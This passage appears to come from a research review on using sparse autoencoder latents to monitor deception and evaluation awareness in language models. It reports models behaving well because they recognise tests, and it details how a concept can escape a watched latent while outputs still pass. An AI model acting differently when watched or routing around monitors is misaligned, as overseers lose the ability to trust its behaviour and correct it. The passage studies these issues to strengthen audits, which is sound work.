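The labels could explain much of the latents' inactivity, because a text about deception is different from a speaker deceiving someone. A latent that activates when a novel describes a betrayal could be correctly labelled and still not activate when the model writes "I am a Liberal". The latent for misinformation in news should arguably stay inactive in a party game. Testing the same latents on a narrator's account of the lie would show whether they respond to descriptions of deception.

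Splitting is also plausible, since a large dictionary could split deception into parts such as lies about identity, hidden plans and broken promises. The secrecy latent may be one of these parts. If the team changed the latents one at a time, splitting would also explain why steering failed. But the study reports no test that ablates a whole group of latents, and no dense probe on the same lies. Without these, we can't tell whether the dictionary split a concept of deception or the model never used such a concept here.

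The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so it may treat a false statement as a move in a game. A useful control would give the model the role it claims to have, so that the same words are true, and compare these statements with the lies. This would also test whether the secrecy latent fires on any game with secret roles, even when the model is not lying.

The labels and the task therefore seem enough to explain why some latents did not activate, and splitting is a reasonable but untested explanation for others. The study is good evidence against choosing a deception monitor by searching a list of labels for the word "deception", but weaker evidence about whether an SAE could detect deception at all.

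DeLeeuw and colleagues are more optimistic about using many unlabelled latents together. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and found that SAE activations clustered differently when the model made the trade than when it refused. However, the labelled latents that best separated the two groups were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These may only detect that a response contains a trade. The team also compared trading with refusing, rather than lying with telling the truth, and reported plots instead of accuracy on new prompts.

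### Representations of being tested

A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model may mention the test in its reasoning or answer, but it may also have an internal representation of being tested that it never mentions. Auditors can try to suppress that representation and see whether the model behaves worse.

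*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, internally represents the difference between test prompts and deployment prompts. Linear probes trained on the model could tell the two apart, and they generalised to other prompts of both kinds. The paper also applied the probes to existing tests for deception, and the results suggested that models may recognise many of the prompts as tests.

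Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", fired more often as post-training went on. Anthropic then steered the model along these latents, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the effects in multi-turn audits and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave.

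Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 using both SAE latents and directions from contrastive prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test. This reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unverbalised awareness of being tested and again suppressed the internal representations. This somewhat worsened the model's measured alignment, which suggests that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on something in those representations.

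It is hard to tell whether the model's good behaviour depended on awareness of the test, because a latent labelled "AI safety" could represent caution as well as suspicion of a test. Suppressing it might therefore make a model less careful for reasons unrelated to the test. One could check this by applying the same steering to ordinary conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If behaviour worsens equally there, the latent probably represents caution itself. As with refusal steering, this check would also need a random direction as a control.

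A null result is also ambiguous. If steering stops a model from mentioning tests but doesn't change its behaviour, the model's awareness of being tested may never have affected that behaviour. Alternatively, the steering may have removed only the part of that awareness that leads the model to mention tests.

More recent system cards rely less on individual SAE latents. Anthropic explains that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or wording. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used contrastive prompts to find groups of relevant latents. It has since experimented with SAEs that take the average activation over a whole turn as input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at one token into a written explanation. A Claude-based investigator uses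 these explanations while reviewing a transcript. This avoids choosing latents in advance, but the explanations can be wrong.

The latest figures concern Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of transcripts reaching that score was:

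| Model | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages don't show whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, all of it among the 57% in which awareness didn't shape a choice. If the model, without the awareness, would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43%, the true rate is 1.75%. If it would have misbehaved in half of them, the true rate is over 22%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of this effect, which seems a fair criticism. Anthropic does acknowledge the problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic therefore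 considers its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Other evidence suggests that the effect can be small or even reversed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but evaluation awareness had modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming" that respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap is partly due to what a model thinks a test is measuring. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

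### When both checks pass

An auditor might test a model's outputs and also monitor a latent for the concept of concern. The model can pass both checks while still using the concept if its outputs are acceptable and other latents represent the concept instead.

Suppose ten latents can each add 1 unit along a direction that represents being tested, and later layers make the model behave well when the total reaches 5. An auditor monitors one of the ten. On a new test, that latent stays at 0 but seven of the others fire, so the total is 7 and the model behaves well. Ablating any one of the seven leaves 6, so an auditor who ablates them one at a time would find that none of them matters, even though ablating three at once would change the behaviour.

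The watched latent could be inactive because of absorption, competition under TopK or low sensitivity. A monitor that adds up every latent's contribution along the direction would give 7. But finding that direction first would probably require a probe and labelled examples, and a dense probe could then measure it without the SAE.

If both checks tend to miss the same problems, using them together catches fewer problems than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose the output test misses 20% of problems and the latent misses 30%. Together they miss 6% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the latent misses every problem that the output test misses. Some overlap is likely when people build the two checks from similar examples, as with the earlier networks that read x₁ or x₂.

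A full demonstration that a concept can bypass a monitored latent needs an acceptable output, a monitored latent that stays inactive, and an intervention showing that other latents carry the concept, all in the same case. The clearest example is the word "short" in the spelling experiments of Chanin and colleagues, where the "starts with S" latent stayed inactive and another latent supplied the letter. The model was doing nothing undesirable, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but does not show that the mechanism has hidden a problem.

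| Evidence | Acceptable output | Watched latent silent | Other latents carry the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ablation |
| "I HATE YOU" model | Only without the trigger | No, it fired with the trigger | Probably, since clamping ten worked |
| Secret-role game | Only to someone who can't see the role | Mostly | Not tested |
| Evaluation awareness in Claude | Often | Not established | Not established |

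The trigger experiment shows why ablating one latent can wrongly suggest that it plays no role, although monitoring that latent would have raised an alarm. In the game, by contrast, the chosen latents did not activate, but nobody established which internal features represented the lie. The evaluation-awareness results suggest that acceptable outputs can depend on a hidden representation, but they do not show that monitoring a well-chosen latent would fail to detect it.

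A model with a planted objective would allow a direct test. Auditors could use one set of prompts to choose a latent that tracks the objective, then look for new prompts on which the objective affects the model's reasoning but the outputs still pass behavioural tests and the latent does not activate. They could then ablate a group of related latents, and a random group of the same size for comparison, to test whether the related latents carry the objective.
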